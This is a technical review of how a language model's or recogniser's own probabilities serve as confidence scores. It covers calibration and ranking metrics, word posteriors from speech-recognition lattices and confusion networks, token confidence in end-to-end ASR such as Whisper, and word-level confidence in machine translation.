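# Using a Language Model's Confidence to Judge and Rank Its Outputs

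## What a confidence score is and what it is used for

A confidence score is a number attached to a piece of machine-produced language, either a single word or a whole output, that should be higher when the piece is more likely to be correct or good. The idea first became established in speech recognition. *Confidence Measures in Speech Recognition* (Cox, 2007) described the score as a number between 0 and 1 for some unit of the recogniser's output, such as a word. Systems that transcribe, translate or answer questions make mistakes, and when they are in use nobody has the right answer to check them against. The score helps a person or a program decide which outputs to trust. It takes the least extra computation when it comes from the probabilities that a language model already computes while producing text.

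### From token probabilities to the probability of a text

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it uses the input and the output so far to compute a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any real number, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always sum to one, so increasing one token's probability reduces the total left for the others.

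A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one every time, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the text and the model runs again. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of 159 papers, write the probability of a complete output y of T tokens, given an input x, as a product over the steps:

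p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give 0.36. Programs usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, because a product of hundreds of numbers below one soon becomes too small to store accurately. The product also shrinks as the text gets longer, whatever its quality. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.12, and fifty give about 0.005. The usual remedy is length normalisation, for instance averaging the log probabilities over the tokens.

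Surprisal expresses a token's probability on a logarithmic scale, as −log₂ p, in bits. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with probability 0.125 has 3 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens that could have come next, weighted by their probabilities:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Four equally probable tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If one token has probability 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. Unlike surprisal, which depends only on the probability of the token the model produced, entropy also depends on the probabilities of the alternatives. A token with probability 0.5 always has a surprisal of 1 bit, but the entropy is 1 bit if a single alternative has the remaining probability and about 3.8 bits if fifty alternatives have 0.01 each.

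Describing older speech and translation systems requires one more term, posterior probability, which is the probability of a word or sentence given the input, normalised over the competing possibilities. Those systems searched for the best sentence using raw scores that did not sum to one. *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (Ueffing and Ney, 2007) points out that the search does not need normalised scores, since dividing every candidate's score by the same constant does not change which is highest, but a confidence score does. If three candidate translations have raw scores of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001, and no others count, their posteriors are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The posterior of a single word is the sum of the posteriors of the candidates that contain it. In a modern language model, softmax has already normalised each step, so the sequence probability is a posterior over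 the texts the model could write.

### Confidence, uncertainty and quality

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, distinguish uncertainty from confidence, which many papers treat as opposites. Uncertainty, U(x), depends only on the input x and measures how widely the possible answers spread. Its standard form is the entropy over all possible responses. Confidence, C(x, s), depends on both the input and a particular answer s, and its simplest form is the sequence probability of s. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. Estimating uncertainty requires the distribution over Paris, Toulouse, Lyon and every other plausible answer, whereas the probability of "Paris" can serve as the confidence in that answer.

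High uncertainty does not necessarily mean that an answer is wrong. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl, as of 2023. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so a model could reasonably split its probability between the two years, and either answer would be acceptable. This is normal in translation, because most sentences have several good translations. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) conclude in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* that when a model spreads its probability over several valid tokens, the spread cannot be treated directly as uncertainty about the token it chose. Similarly, a valid wording can have a low probability because other wordings are also valid.

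Whether confidence or uncertainty better predicts correctness seems to depend on the setting. Lin and colleagues found that confidence was the more reliable indicator of whether a given response was correct in their question-answering experiments. *CritiCal* (2025) included definitions of both terms in its prompts to five models. Uncertainty scores matched actual accuracy more closely on open-ended questions, while confidence scores did better on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because a short list of options lets a model eliminate the wrong ones. The two results do not conflict outright, because Lin and colleagues computed their scores from the similarity of several sampled answers, whereas *CritiCal* prompted models to assess themselves.

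A related term is quality estimation. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (Dinh and Niehues, 2026) defines it as scoring a model's output when no ground-truth output is available. Reference-based metrics, by contrast, compare the output with a ground-truth one. BLEU, for example, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human translation. The most straightforward quality estimate is the model's own probability, but a separate program can also estimate quality, and it can score text from any source.

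Researchers need references again when they test an estimator, because they have to know which outputs were good. That depends on the criterion they choose. For example, the answer "10 cents" does not exactly match the reference "$0.10", but it counts as correct if the two are compared by meaning. Liang and colleagues complain that researchers label correctness by different criteria, often without stating them, and then compare their results as if the criteria were the same.

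### Four uses and what each requires

Confidence scores can help a translator who corrects machine output find doubtful words. A program scores every word and flags those below a threshold. *Estimation of Confidence Measures for Machine Translation* (Sanchis, Juan and Vidal, 2007) treats this task as ordinary two-class classification, with each word either correct or incorrect. Each word needs its own score because a low probability for a whole sentence doesn't show which words are wrong, and a sentence that is mostly wrong may still contain stretches worth keeping.

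Accepting or rejecting an output requires a single score for the whole output and a cut-off fixed in advance. Lin and colleagues call this selective generation, in which the system withholds a low-confidence answer or passes it to someone for further checking. This matters most for medical or legal questions. The scores' numerical values can matter here as well as their order. For example, an operator who will tolerate errors in one out of twenty accepted answers needs to know how often answers with a score of 0.95 are correct.

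Suppose an agency has ten thousand machine translations and money to check five hundred. It needs to rank translations of different sentences, whether easy or hard, short or long, but it doesn't need a threshold. Raw sequence probability works poorly for this because it falls as outputs get longer. A faultless translation of fifty tokens, each with probability 0.9, scores 0.005, while a wrong translation of two tokens, each with probability 0.5, scores 0.25. The agency would therefore check the faultless translation before the wrong one.

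Choosing among candidates for one input is in some ways easier. The system takes an N-best list, the N highest-scoring outputs for that input, and reorders it by a new score to keep the best. This is called reranking. Only the order within the list matters, so anything the candidates share doesn't affect the result, including the difficulty of the input and the constant that turns raw scores into posteriors. The uncertainty U(x) is therefore no use for reranking, since it is the same for every candidate, though it may be quite good at identifying inputs that deserve a check. Ueffing and Ney also list a variant in which the candidates come from several translation systems. This is somewhat harder, because the raw scores of different systems may not be on the same scale.

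### Measuring how good a score is

Researchers judge a confidence score on calibration and discrimination, which *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) treats as complementary. A score is well calibrated if it matches how often outputs with that score are correct, so about 80% of outputs scored 0.8 should be correct. Discrimination is how well the score separates correct outputs from incorrect ones, regardless of its numerical values. Suppose five answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the answers scored 0.7 and 0.3 are wrong. Halving every score preserves the order and therefore the discrimination, but it makes the scores too low on average, at 0.33, when 60% of the answers are correct. Scoring every answer 0.6 would match the overall accuracy but give no way to rank the answers. Liang and colleagues note that any such constant score has a calibration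 error of zero.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The five answers make six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct one scores higher in five of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

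Average precision summarises the precision–recall curve, and many papers report it as AUPRC. It is computed by going down the ranking, recording the share of answers so far that are correct each time a correct answer appears, and averaging those shares. In the example, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, which average to 0.92. Unlike AUROC, average precision has a chance level that depends on the data. It equals the share of the class being sought, which is 0.6 here. When the aim is to find errors and only 3% of words are wrong, random scores give about 0.03, so a result of 0.2 is respectable.

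F1 requires a threshold. For finding errors, precision is the share of flagged items that are wrong, recall is the share of wrong items that are flagged, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). In the example, flagging everything below 0.5 catches one of the two errors with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.67. Raising the threshold to 0.75 catches both errors with one false alarm, and F1 rises to 0.80. Because F1 can change with the threshold even when the scores stay the same, Marashian and colleagues choose their threshold on separate development data.

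All of these measures require each output to be labelled either right or wrong. Where people grade quality on a scale, as they often do for translations, Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how closely scores and grades follow a straight line. Scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have a correlation of 1 with grades of 40, 60 and 80. Swapping the last two grades lowers the correlation to 0.5. Grades of 10, 20 and 90 are in the same order as the scores, but the correlation is only 0.92 because the points don't lie on a straight line.

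The measure used to evaluate a confidence score should match how the score will be used, but often it does not. AUROC and average precision are usually computed over answers to many different inputs, so a high value is weak evidence that a score can pick the best of ten candidates for one input. Liang and colleagues counted 146 papers that test scores against correctness, and 81 of them report only ranking measures. The published results in more than half of these papers therefore don't show whether answers scored 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time.

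### From speech recognition to pretrained models

Speech researchers developed the study of confidence scores in the 1990s. In *Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition*, Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues (1997) defined confidence as the posterior probability that a word is correct, given a set of observations about it. They wrote that earlier work had mostly used the scores to spot keywords and to reject words outside the recogniser's vocabulary. They proposed further uses, such as adapting a recogniser to new speech only where its confidence was high. In *An Experimental Study on Confidence Measures for Robust Speech Recognition*, Huang and Jiang (1998) called a reliable confidence measure one of the most critical components of a practical system.

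Researchers began applying the idea to machine translation in 2003. According to Ueffing and Ney, the first were Simona Gandrabur and George Foster, who used a neural network to score suggestions of up to four words in an interactive translation tool. *Confidence Measures for Statistical Machine Translation* (Ueffing and Ney, 2003) extended word posteriors to translation. That summer, a team of eight at a Johns Hopkins University workshop tried neural networks and a naive Bayes classifier on words and sentences, mainly sentences, and reported the work in *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2003). Their conference paper of the same title, a year later, noted that correctness is not intuitively clear for a translation and proposed several ways to define it.

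Researchers then changed the name for a system's assessment of its own output to "quality estimation", according to *Confidence Measures*, a guide to the machine translation literature. They also widened what they predicted. In 2011, Lucia Specia was predicting how long a person would need to correct a sentence. From 2012, the field's annual workshop on statistical translation included quality estimation as a shared task, which gave researchers common data to compete on.

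With pretrained language models, which learn from large amounts of general text before any particular task, researchers returned to the model's own probabilities as a measure of confidence. Liang and colleagues describe scores based on token probabilities as the earliest and most studied group and the usual baselines. They also describe newer methods that use a model's internal states or compare the meanings of repeated samples. Another option is to ask the model to state its confidence in words. The choice depends on what information the model makes available. Marashian and colleagues observe that closed commercial models frequently return token probabilities with their text. For models that return only text, Lin and colleagues built scores from the agreement among several sampled answers.

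## Computing word confidence in speech recognition

The speech recognisers of the 1990s combined two models. An acoustic model supplied p(A | W), the probability of the recorded audio A if the speaker had said the word sequence W. A language model supplied p(W), the probability of that word sequence before anyone heard the audio. Bayes' decision rule picks the sentence with the highest posterior probability, which depends on both:

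p(W | A) = p(A | W) × p(W) / p(A)

The denominator, p(A), is the probability of the audio regardless of which words were spoken. Recognisers left it out of the search because it is the same for every candidate, but computing a confidence score requires it. The product p(A | W) × p(W) might be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ for the winning sentence on a clear recording and 10⁻²³⁰⁰ for the winner on a noisy one. The noisy result is still safer if its closest rival scores 10⁻²³¹⁰ and the clear one has a rival at almost 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. The product also depends on the length of the recording, because the acoustic model adds a factor for each frame, a slice of about ten milliseconds of audio.

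Dividing by p(A) would solve both problems. However, p(A) is the sum of p(A | W) × p(W) over every word sequence a speaker could produce, which is too many terms for any program to add up. In *Confidence Measures for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition*, Wessel, Schlüter and colleagues (2001) replaced p(A) with the same sum taken over only the sentences that the recogniser had considered.

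### Word posteriors from a word graph

A recogniser of this kind can store the alternatives from its search in a word graph, also called a lattice. Each edge of the graph holds one word with a start time, an end time and a score that combines the two models. Every path from the beginning of the graph to its end is a complete sentence. There are far too many paths to list. *Finding consensus in speech recognition* (Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, 2000) reports about 10⁸¹ paths in the graphs for 2,427 telephone utterances.

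The forward-backward algorithm adds up the paths without listing them. The forward sum at a point in the graph is the total score of all the partial paths that lead to it, and the backward sum is the total score of all the ways to continue from it to the end. Multiplying an edge's own score by the forward sum at its start and the backward sum at its end gives the total score of all the sentences that use that edge. Dividing by the total for the whole graph gives the edge's posterior probability.

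The table shows a worked example using an invented graph for a recording of someone saying "two tickets". The graph includes "two" with two slightly different end times, and "new" as an alternative.

| Word | Frames | Score | Forward sum | Backward sum | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | 0–30 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| two | 0–33 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| new | 0–30 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
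| tickets | 30–80 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| tickets | 33–80 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 |

The forward sum at frame 30 is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, because "two" and "new" can both end there. The total for the graph is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.2. The first edge therefore has a posterior of 1 × 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 0.3.

Of the three edges for the opening word, "new" has the highest posterior, at 0.4, but the other edges are both copies of "two", and their posteriors add up to 0.6. Real graphs contain many such copies of a word because the audio rarely determines the exact frame where one word ends and the next begins. When Wessel and colleagues used the posterior of a single edge as the confidence score, it barely beat the baseline of accepting every word, because a correct word whose probability was split among ten nearly identical copies could score lower than a wrong word with one copy.

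Last, they tried three ways of adding up the posteriors of copies of the same word that overlap in time. The first adds every copy that overlaps the word at all, which can give a total above 1, since a sentence such as "very very good" may contribute two copies that both overlap a longer "very". The second adds only the copies that cover the word's middle frame, and the third adds up the copies separately at each frame and takes the highest total. These two methods avoid totals above 1 because a path has only one word at any frame. In the example, all three methods give 0.6 for "two" and 0.4 for "new".

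### Scaling the scores

The acoustic models of the time treated successive frames as independent evidence, although neighbouring frames sound much alike. They therefore counted almost the same evidence many times, which exaggerated the differences between sentences' scores. This has a large effect on the posteriors, which depend on the scale of the scores. It does no harm when the recogniser only has to find the best sentence, because multiplying every log score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged.

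Suppose three sentences have natural-log scores of −100, −105 and −110. Taking exponentials and normalising gives posteriors of 0.993, 0.007 and almost 0. Multiplying the log scores by 0.1 first, to get −10, −10.5 and −11, gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. This raises the confidence of a word that appears only in the second and third sentences from 0.007 to about 0.49. Without scaling, nearly every word in the best sentence gets a score close to 1, so the scores can't be used to tell right words from wrong ones. But the factor can also be too small. As it approaches zero, all paths become equally probable, and a word's confidence depends only on how many paths contain it.

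Researchers choose the factor by trying several values on recordings with known transcripts. Recognisers already had a related setting, the language model weight, which multiplied the language model's log probabilities to keep the acoustic scores from outweighing them. Mangu and colleagues used a weight of 12 in their telephone speech system. When computing posteriors, they got the best results by leaving the language model's log probabilities unchanged and dividing the acoustic ones by 12. This keeps the ranking of sentences the same but spreads the probability over more of them. The same rule worked without new tuning on broadcast news, where the weight was 13.

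### How well word posteriors find errors

Wessel and colleagues evaluated their scores by the confidence error rate. A program accepts each word whose score is above a threshold and flags the rest as errors, and the confidence error rate is the share of words for which this decision is wrong. The baseline accepts every word, so its rate is the share of recognised words that are wrong. If a recogniser outputs 1,000 words and 150 are wrong, the baseline rate is 15%. If the program then flags 100 words and 70 of them are wrong, it has made 30 false alarms and missed 80 errors. Its rate is 11%, a relative reduction of 27%. Words that the recogniser left out don't count, because they have no score.

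Wessel and colleagues tested five corpora in Dutch, German and English, ranging from train timetable enquiries to broadcast news. Posteriors from word graphs cut the confidence error rate by 19% to 35% relative to the baseline, more than any of the alternatives they tried.

One alternative was acoustic stability, which counts how often a word reappears in the same place when the same audio is recognised repeatedly with different balances between the acoustic and language models. Another was hypothesis density, the number of edges that compete with a word at the same time, on the theory that a word with many competitors is less reliable. Neither measure uses the competitors' probabilities. For example, a word with twenty very improbable competitors looks doubtful by hypothesis density, but its posterior stays close to 1. Wessel, Macherey and Ney had already found on three corpora that posteriors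 clearly outperformed both measures (*A comparison of word graph and n-best list based confidence measures*, 1999).

Posteriors can also come from an N-best list, but word graphs gave better results in both studies. A likely reason, according to Mangu and colleagues, is that the number of possible sentences grows roughly exponentially with the length of an utterance, so a list of fixed length covers less of the probability for longer utterances. Graph size matters for a similar reason. In *Impact of word graph density on the quality of posterior probability based confidence measures*, Fabian, Lieb and colleagues (2003) found that denser graphs gave significantly better confidence scores on two corpora of spontaneous German.

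Summing does not help when every hypothesis contains the same error. In the invented graph, "tickets" has a total posterior of 1 because all the paths end with it. If the speaker had used a name missing from the recogniser's vocabulary, no path could contain the right word, and "tickets" would still score 1. In the telephone speech that Mangu and colleagues studied, a quarter of the positions had only one candidate word. That word was right 97% of the time, and the posteriors could not reveal the errors in the other 3%. More generally, they note that posteriors tend to overestimate accuracy, because the graph leaves out part of the probability that belongs to other sentences.

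### Confusion networks

Mangu and colleagues dealt with overlapping copies of a word by turning the graph into a confusion network, a sequence of positions with a set of competing words at each. Their program first deletes edges with posteriors below 0.001, since even a very improbable path can force two competing words into different positions. It then merges copies of the same word, starting with those that overlap most in time and have the highest posteriors. Finally, it groups different words that compete for the same position, favouring probable words that sound alike. If the posteriors at a position add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that no word belongs there.

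A confusion network gives each word a confidence score and can also produce a better transcript. Choosing the most probable sentence minimises the chance of making any error in it, but most users care more about how many words are wrong. Mangu and colleagues give an example with ten candidates for an utterance of "I'm doing fine". The most probable candidate was "I do inside", with a probability of 0.16 and all three words wrong. "By doing fine" had a probability of only 0.11, but its words also occurred in many other candidates, which gave them posteriors of 0.45, 0.49 and 0.28. Its expected number of correct words was therefore 1.22, against 0.79 for "I do inside". Picking the most probable word at each position favours sentences with a higher expected number of correct words.

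This method lowered the word error rate on telephone conversations from 38.5% to 37.3%. The share of sentences with at least one error rose slightly, from 65.3% to 65.8%, as expected, because the method no longer optimises for whole sentences. On broadcast news, the word error rate fell from 33.1% to 32.5%, with most of the gain in utterances of more than 25 words. These small improvements required no change to the recogniser's models.

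Confusion networks seem to produce confidence scores about as good as those from the time-based sums of Wessel and colleagues. Mangu and colleagues cite a comparison by Gunnar Evermann and Philip Woodland in which either method could be slightly better, depending on the acoustic model and the size of the graph.

### Recognisers without a word graph

Most recent recognisers are end-to-end systems, in which one neural network turns audio into text. Many of them write a transcript token by token, as a language model does, and compute a softmax probability for each token. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, point out that such systems, including OpenAI's widely used Whisper, don't produce word graphs, so the older methods can't be applied directly. The simplest confidence score is the token's own probability. Since a word may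 consist of several tokens, scoring a word also requires choosing how to combine their probabilities.

If a word's three tokens have probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.30, their product is 0.29, their minimum is 0.30 and their mean is 0.76. The product is the model's probability of producing the word as those three tokens, given everything before it. Using the minimum assumes that a word is only as reliable as its least probable token. The mean hides the low-probability token, even though a single wrong token makes the word wrong.

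*An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition* (Oneață, Caranica and colleagues, 2021) compared the sum, minimum and average of a word's token log probabilities on four English test sets. Summing log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. On clean audiobook recordings, AUROC was 0.824 for the sum, 0.825 for the minimum and 0.809 for the average. On Common Voice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers, the figures were 0.648, 0.627 and 0.609. Across all the results, the sum and the minimum were significantly better than the average and did not differ significantly from each other. The paper suggests that averaging does worse because it removes the effect of length, and words with more tokens were wrong more often.

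Later results are mostly similar. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a transcription system for lectures and interviews, reports that the sum and the minimum of Whisper's scores worked equally well, and both worked better than the mean. *Confidence estimation for lattice-based and lattice-free automatic speech recognition* (Caranica, Oneaţă and colleagues, 2021) reports less consistent results for Romanian. The minimum was usually best, but the mean sometimes beat the sum.

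The Romanian study also compared older word-graph confidence scores with newer end-to-end scores on the same transcripts. A word-graph recogniser produced the transcripts, and an end-to-end model then computed the probability of each token in them. The end-to-end scores were as good as the word-graph scores or better. The comparison is probably biased towards the end-to-end method, because its scores came from a second model trained on more speech, whereas the word-graph scores came from the system that had made the errors. The results also depended on which token's probability was used. On read speech, the end-to-end model's probability for the token in the transcript gave an AUROC of 0.84 when a word's score was the minimum over its tokens. The probability of the token the model ranked highest gave only 0.72, since that token may not be the one in the transcript.

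The problem of multiple copies returns with tokens, because the same word can be written as more than one token sequence. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Word-Level Confidence For Subword End-to-End ASR*, give the example of "morning", which a recogniser can write as "mor" + "ning" or "morn" + "ing". The word's probability is split between the two sequences, so the product of the token probabilities in either one is too low. *Pisets* gives a similar example with "cat", which Whisper can also write with a capital letter or as "C" + "at". If the reference transcript and the output divide a word differently, a token-by-token comparison also counts two errors in a correct word. Qiu and colleagues therefore labelled whole words as right or wrong when training a separate confidence model. Giving that model eight candidate transcripts instead of one raised its AUROC on voice searches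 from 0.923 to 0.941, so agreement between candidates still helped without a word graph.

### What recent tests find

Token probabilities can separate right words from wrong ones quite well when the speech resembles the training data. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, 2026) tested a recogniser trained on 360 hours of audiobooks, using the mean probability of a word's tokens as its confidence score. On clean audiobooks, AUROC was 0.931, and confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points. On Common Voice, where the recogniser's word error rate was 45.8%, AUROC fell to 0.792 and the average gap grew to 24 points. Normalised cross entropy was negative on Common Voice, which means that, by this measure, the scores were worse than giving every word the overall accuracy as its confidence.

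Jia and Van hamme trace some of the error to beam search, a decoding method that keeps several partial transcripts and ranks them by their total log probability. A token that is unlikely at its own step can still end up in the winning transcript because the following tokens fit well, but its own probability stays low. Even when it is correct, a token ranked second at its step can't have a probability above 0.5, and one ranked third can't exceed a third. Some correct tokens therefore score too low, although the recogniser is overconfident elsewhere. In a word graph, the backward sum would have included what came after the word in its confidence score.

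Noise makes confident errors more common. Huo and colleagues tested a medium-sized English version of Whisper on 400 sentences at 29 noise levels, from speech 10 decibels louder than the noise to speech 18 decibels quieter. They counted tokens that were wrong but had a probability of at least 0.7. These made up an average of 11% of all tokens when the speech was 5 to 18 decibels quieter than the noise, and 5% when it was 5 to 10 decibels louder. Some confident errors are unavoidable, since even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong about one in ten of the tokens it scores at 0.9. The token-by-token comparison may also have counted some correct words as errors, as in the "morning" example. Still, tokens with scores above 0.7 were wrong more often as the noise increased.

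Whisper's word error rate began to climb steeply once the noise was louder than the speech, but its calibration held up until the noise was 5 to 10 decibels louder. Between those points, its confidence fell roughly as much as its accuracy. At every noise level, confidence was a weak guide to which tokens were correct. Even with little noise, the threshold that made the two error rates equal accepted about 25% of incorrect tokens and rejected about 25% of correct ones.

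Streaming recognisers display words while a person is still talking, so they have to score a word before receiving all of its audio. *Earlybird* (2026) presents a small English model of this type and reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 3.7 to 5.5 points for words still in progress, counting only cases where every earlier word was right. Calibration was worse on spoken commands, which were unlike the training data.

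Researchers can also recover some of the word graph's information from a list of candidate transcripts. Wong and Chen (2026), in *Goodness-of-pronunciation without phoneme time alignment*, used the large version of Whisper to produce 200 candidate transcripts for each recording of English read aloud by Mandarin speakers. They standardised capitals, punctuation and numbers, removed duplicates, and combined the rest into a confusion network. Choosing the most probable word at each position gave a word error rate of 15.36%, compared with 16.22% for Whisper's top candidate. With ten candidates, the error rate still fell from 16.25% to 15.66%, and the method needed much less computation. Wong and Chen did not test how well the word posteriors detect recognition errors, but they found a correlation of 0.48 between the log posterior of the word each speaker was supposed to read and human ratings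 of its pronunciation.

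## Computing word confidence in machine translation

The statistical translation systems of the early 2000s worked much like speech recognisers, but with a translation model in place of the acoustic model. The translation model gave the probability of the source sentence given a candidate translation. These systems also kept the runners-up in a word graph or an N-best list, so the forward-backward sums still applied. The difficulty was deciding when two candidates contained the same word. In a recogniser, two copies of a word match if they overlap in time, but a translated word has no start or end time, and its position changes whenever the system reorders, adds or omits other words.

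In 2003, Ueffing and Ney used the German question "was hast du gesagt ?" and four candidate English translations to illustrate the problem. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Candidate | Probability | Position of "?" |
|---|---|---|
| what did you say ? | 0.4 | 5 |
| what have you said ? | 0.2 | 5 |
| what did you just say ? | 0.3 | 6 |
| what you did say . | 0.1 | none |

Three of the candidates end in a question mark, and their probabilities add up to 0.9. But a program that checks only the fifth position finds the question mark in two of them and gives it a posterior of 0.6, because the word "just" moves it to the sixth position in the other.

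Their first remedy was to use positions in the source sentence instead. The translation system recorded which German words each English word translated. All three question marks came from the German question mark, so this method gives a confidence of 0.9. They tested it on twelve translation directions, using travel and appointment dialogues and technical manuals, and in ten it had a lower confidence error rate than the method based on fixed English positions. A word like "just", which translates nothing in the source, has no source position. The method gave all such words a confidence of 1, although a word added without a source may well be a mistake.

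### Matching words across candidates

In their 2007 article, Ueffing and Ney compared four definitions that need only the candidates and their scores. In the formulas below, P(E) is the probability of candidate E given the source sentence, after scaling and after normalising over the list or graph. The strictest definition uses a fixed position and served mainly as a baseline:

p_i(e) = Σ P(E), over candidates E with the word e in position i

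The second allows the word to move by up to t places in either direction:

p_i,t(e) = p_i−t(e) + … + p_i(e) + … + p_i+t(e)

They used a window of three positions on each side. The sum is as easy to compute from a word graph as from a list, since it only adds fixed-position posteriors. As with overlapping copies in speech recognition, the total can exceed 1 if a candidate repeats the word within the window.

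The third definition uses the Levenshtein alignment, which pairs up the words of two sentences so that the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions turn one into the other. Suppose the system's output is A B C D E and another candidate is B C G E F. The alignment matches B, C and E in the two sentences, pairs D with G, and leaves A and F unpaired. The candidate therefore adds its probability to the scores of B, C and E, but not to those of A and D. With fixed positions it would add to none of the five scores, because each shared word is one place further left in the candidate.

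p_lev(e, i) = Σ P(E), over candidates E in which e is the partner of position i

The program has to align the output with every candidate separately. That is practical for an N-best list, but Ueffing and Ney knew of no efficient way to do it on a word graph.

A Levenshtein alignment also can't cross over itself. Between "what did you say ?" and "what you did say .", it can match "did" or "you" but not both. The fourth definition avoids this by ignoring order and counting words:

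p_e(n) = Σ P(E), over candidates E that contain e exactly n times

The sum of the terms from n upwards is the probability that the translation contains the word at least n times. Suppose candidates with a total probability of 0.95 contain "the", and candidates with a total of 0.4 contain it at least twice. The first "the" in the output then scores 0.95 and the second 0.4. This definition needs an N-best list too, because a word graph doesn't record how often a word occurs on the whole path.

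Ignoring order loses information about which words belong together. Zens and Ney (2006), in *N-Gram Posterior Probabilities for Statistical Machine Translation*, extended the idea from single words to sequences of words. For each sequence, they added up the probabilities of the candidate translations containing it, counting a candidate once for each time the sequence occurs in it. They used the results to rerank whole translations.

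### Scores from phrase tables

All four definitions depend on alternatives from the system that produced the translation. Ueffing and Ney (2005), in *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation using Phrase-Based Translation Models*, introduced a score that doesn't. It uses a phrase table, which lists short word sequences in the source language with their possible translations and the probabilities of each. Researchers extract the table from a large collection of translated text. To score a word e, the program finds every stretch of the source sentence that appears in the table, looks up its translations, and adds up the scores of those that contain e:

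Q(e) = Σ score(source phrase, target phrase), over pairs whose target phrase contains e

p(e) = Q(e) / Σ Q(e′), over all target words e′

A phrase pair's score combines the language model's probability for the target phrase with translation probabilities, in both directions, for the phrases and their individual words. Nothing outside the phrase affects the score. Leaving out the language model barely changed the results, perhaps because it could score only a few words at a time.

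The second formula makes the scores of all target words add up to 1, so the words in a translation with ten different words can't have an average score above 0.1. A word's score is therefore not the probability that the word is correct, though comparing it with a chosen threshold can still separate correct words from incorrect ones.

Ueffing and Ney compared it with a simpler score from IBM model 1, an early model that translates word by word. That score is the highest probability of e given any single word in the source sentence. If the source contains the German word "Bank", for example, "bank" and "bench" each get the same score regardless of the rest of the sentence. A phrase table may contain longer phrases that distinguish the two meanings.

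### What counts as a correct word

Since a sentence can have several good translations, researchers who test these scores have to choose how to label words as correct. Ueffing and Ney labeled words in two ways, each named after a common measure of translation quality. Under the word error rate (WER), a word is correct if the Levenshtein alignment pairs it with the same word in the reference. Under the position-independent error rate (PER), a word is correct if it appears anywhere in the reference, at least as many times as in the translation. If the reference is "we can do that" and the translation is "we can that do", all four words are correct under PER, but at least one is wrong under WER.

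When a translation has several references, a program can compare it with the nearest one only, or it can pool them and count a word as correct if it matches any of them. For a test set of European Parliament speeches with two references, 69.8% of the translated words were correct under WER with the nearest reference, and 76.5% with pooled references. Under PER, the figures were 76.5% and 81.5%. The share of wrong words in the same translations therefore ranged from 18.5% to 30.2%, depending on the definition.

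Pooling also made errors easier to detect, raising AUROC for five of the six scores under PER and for all six under WER. A plausible reason is that scoring against only the nearest reference counts some good words as errors merely because a different translator chose them, and no confidence score should be expected to flag those words.

People can label the words instead. For *Word- and Sentence-level Confidence Measures for Machine Translation* (2009), Raybaud, Lavecchia and colleagues had annotators judge 500 sentences machine-translated from English to French. The annotators had few rules, chiefly to trust their first impression, and they marked 16.5% of the words as wrong. Raybaud and colleagues acknowledged that such labels are slow to produce and depend heavily on who makes them. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) dealt with disagreement between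 annotators by using data in which each translation has several edited versions.

As in speech recognition, the word labels don't cover omissions. If a system leaves out "not", every word it did write may be correct.

### Expected errors and Bayes risk

Bayes risk helps explain which posterior should suit which label. The risk of an output is its average loss over all possible right answers, weighted by their probabilities. If the loss is 1 for a sentence with any mistake, the most probable sentence has the lowest risk. If the loss is instead the number of wrong words, the risk depends on word posteriors, as in confusion networks.

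Ney, Popović and Sündermann (2004), in *Error Measures and Bayes Decision Rules Revisited with Applications to POS Tagging*, derived this for the task of labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Every word gets exactly one tag, so positions can't shift. The expected number of errors is:

R = Σ (1 − p_n), over positions n

Here p_n is the posterior probability of the tag chosen at position n. Three tags with posteriors of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 have 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7 expected errors.

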